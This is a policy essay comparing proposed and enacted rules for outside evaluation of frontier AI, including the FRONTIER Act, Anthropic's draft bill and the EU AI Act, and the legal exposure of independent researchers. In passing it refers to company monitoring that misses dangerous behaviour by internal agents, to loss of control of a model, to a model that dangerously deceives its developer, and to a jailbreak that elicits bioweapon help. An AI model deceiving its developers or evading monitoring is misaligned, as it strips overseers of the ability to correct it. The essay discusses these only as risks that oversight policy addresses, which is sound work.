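In June 2026 McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they would propose safety standards for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*. Such standards would fill a gap in SB 53, which doesn't define a competent evaluator. However, Congress may prevent California from carrying out the plan.

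### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and records that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

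The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside evaluation. The largest developers would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
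| What does it examine? | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough |
| How often? | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who can do it? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Who gets the report first? | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
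| Is the evaluator immune from lawsuits? | No | Almost entirely |

Both kinds of evaluator would have a right to the staff, records and systems they reasonably need. The developer could impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. By comparison, Apollo Research had to negotiate for the right to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

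The bill would also let developers redact verification reports only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would require them to justify each redaction. Federal officials could read the full report. By comparison, Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's October assessment, though the bill's trade secrets exception might still cover much of what it removed.

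If a verifier finds that a company's monitoring misses dangerous behaviour by its internal agents, the company has 14 days to explain how it will fix the problem. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fix is adequate. The company must send that judgement to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

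A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would propose their own methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out.

But the test verifiers must apply is hard. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, so verifiers would be making a political judgement as well as a technical one.

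Verifiers would also have broad immunity. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Suppose a verifier knowingly approved a useless monitoring system, and an agent then carried out a cyberattack that cost a bank $2 billion but physically hurt nobody. The bank could not sue the verifier, but it could still sue the developer, whom this clause doesn't protect.

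A verifier that skipped obvious tests could therefore lose its licence but would not have to pay damages. If the law capped damages instead, even a small non-profit would not need this much protection.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposal

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's rules on evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

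These rules resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft neither licenses evaluators nor sets standards for them. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

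The draft would also give less weight to an evaluator's warning. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer and the public from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

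Without a licence requirement, evaluators could start work sooner, and a hostile administration could not refuse licences to organisations it disliked. But Anthropic could have limited political interference by giving the licensing decision to an independent body, instead of choosing self-certification, which removes the check altogether. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

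Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted in law, and that its wording on overriding state laws needed revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had addressed details without acknowledging the main fault. He considered it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such terms even as a starting point.

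The draft also left out ideas from Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. In November, Amodei went further than the draft in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

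Anthropic has an advantage because it already hosts METR, so it would find compulsory evaluators easier to accept than a rival that hosts no evaluators would. But a power to block training would restrict Anthropic too. Whether the plan would favour large companies depends mostly on which developers it covers and who approves the evaluators, neither of which can be settled in an outline.

### The EU AI Act

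The EU AI Act, which is already law, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets them use their own staff. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access.

The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, wrote in April that the Commission's more specific draft rules included access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run the model, and everything the developer's employees can access. Transluce and Apollo do not have that much access to OpenAI. The institute welcomed the draft partly because it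 expected clear rules to prevent long court battles over what the Commission may see.

These powers help only the people the Commission appoints, and it need not appoint anyone. Companies that sign the voluntary EU Code of Practice accept a broader duty. They must normally use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

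EU whistleblower law also covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, so it could protect a paid evaluator who reports a developer for breaking the law. A researcher with an ordinary user account would probably not qualify, because she wouldn't have learned of the breach through work for the company.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The think tank interface's *Position Statement* argues for compulsory evaluation. It compares internal assessment to letting developers write and grade their own exams, and notes that the EU requires outside checks for syringes, boilers and very large online platforms. The comparison is fair with respect to conflicts of interest, but an inspector knows how much pressure a boiler should withstand, whereas the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult"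 to build AI evaluations that measure what they are meant to.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can confirm safety claims and add expertise. This approach would let companies decide when an assessment is appropriate, and companies with more to hide would have more reason to decline.

An evaluation that cost $5 million a year would be about 0.15% of the average yearly AI spending of a developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, and 1.5% at the lower one. Engineers' time would add to this. Companies of that size can afford it, but the same requirements would be a serious burden on a company with ten employees. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and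 leaves start-ups alone.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let developers choose and pay their evaluators, which creates a risk of capture. Neither payment rule stops a developer from switching to a more lenient firm the next year. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act have a licence to lose, which is the Act's main advantage over Anthropic's draft. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, still finds the Act too weak, arguing that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent. By contrast, Fathom (2026), which had itself promoted the idea of private verifiers, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

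The government could do the inspections instead. One bill in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) would let the health secretary audit the AI that some Medicare insurers use when deciding whether to approve treatment. Government inspectors aren't paid by the companies they inspect, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

There may not be enough qualified evaluators for any of these schemes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier would start at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so it would never start if nobody qualified. A strict reading of "independence" could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, because they have personal ties to AI companies. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers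 and how independent they were.

A shortage of auditors is a reason to introduce audits gradually, starting with the largest developers, and to protect independent researchers, who need no licence and already find flaws at no cost to the government.

### Appointed auditors and uninvited researchers

| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation required? | Access for evaluators? | Protection from retaliation? | Standards for evaluators? |
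|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report | Recommendations | Recommended | No legal right | Safe harbour recommended | None binding |
| SB 53 | Law | No, only disclosure | No | Only for some employees | No |
| SB 813 | Bill, stalled in 2025 | No, voluntary | By agreement | None described | State approves the panels |
| McNerney and Bauer-Kahan plan | Proposal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
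| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, for large developers | Yes, with penalties | None in its audit rules | Licence for verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft | Unintroduced draft | Yes | Not stated | None described | No, self-certification |
| Amodei's proposal | Proposal | Yes | Yes, inside the laboratories | None described | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | Law | Only if the Commission decides | Yes, for its experts | Whistleblower rules | The Commission selects its experts |

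Lawmakers are creating work for appointed auditors but doing very little for researchers who test without an invitation. Even the measures that offer real protection exclude these researchers. The EU Code's ban on retaliation covers evaluators whom companies select, and the UK's testing defence will cover people whom ministers authorise. Only the California report recommended a safe harbour for third-party evaluators in general, and the legislature did not adopt it.

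The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a right of access and near-total immunity, but nothing in its audit rules would stop a company from suing a researcher who tests its model through an ordinary account. She could also lose the account. This would be true even if she found a jailbreak that gets a leading model to help design a biological weapon, one of the dangers the bill is meant to prevent.

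She might not even be able to use the bill's reporting system. Any member of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident", which the bill defines as stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophe, loss of control of a model, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused falls outside this definition. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review hers.

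The FRONTIER Act covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an appointed verifier would have no duty to check whether a chatbot invents criminal records, gives a 14-year-old dangerous diet advice or ranks women below equally qualified men. Uninvited researchers would still have to find most of these problems.

These bills regulate developers, and Congress could address researchers' legal risks in a separate law, so the omission doesn't prove that legislators oppose protecting researchers. But the FRONTIER Act might make it harder for states to help researchers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53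 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

A developer could argue that the clause also blocks a state law that bars developers from suspending researchers who test for catastrophic risks. The state might reply that testing by an uninvited researcher is not an audit, or that its law applies to every kind of product. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating that states remain free to protect good-faith testers. It could also add a federal safe harbour to the bill. The safe harbour would need a definition of good faith and someone other than the developer to apply it, but it would need no licences and few new staff.
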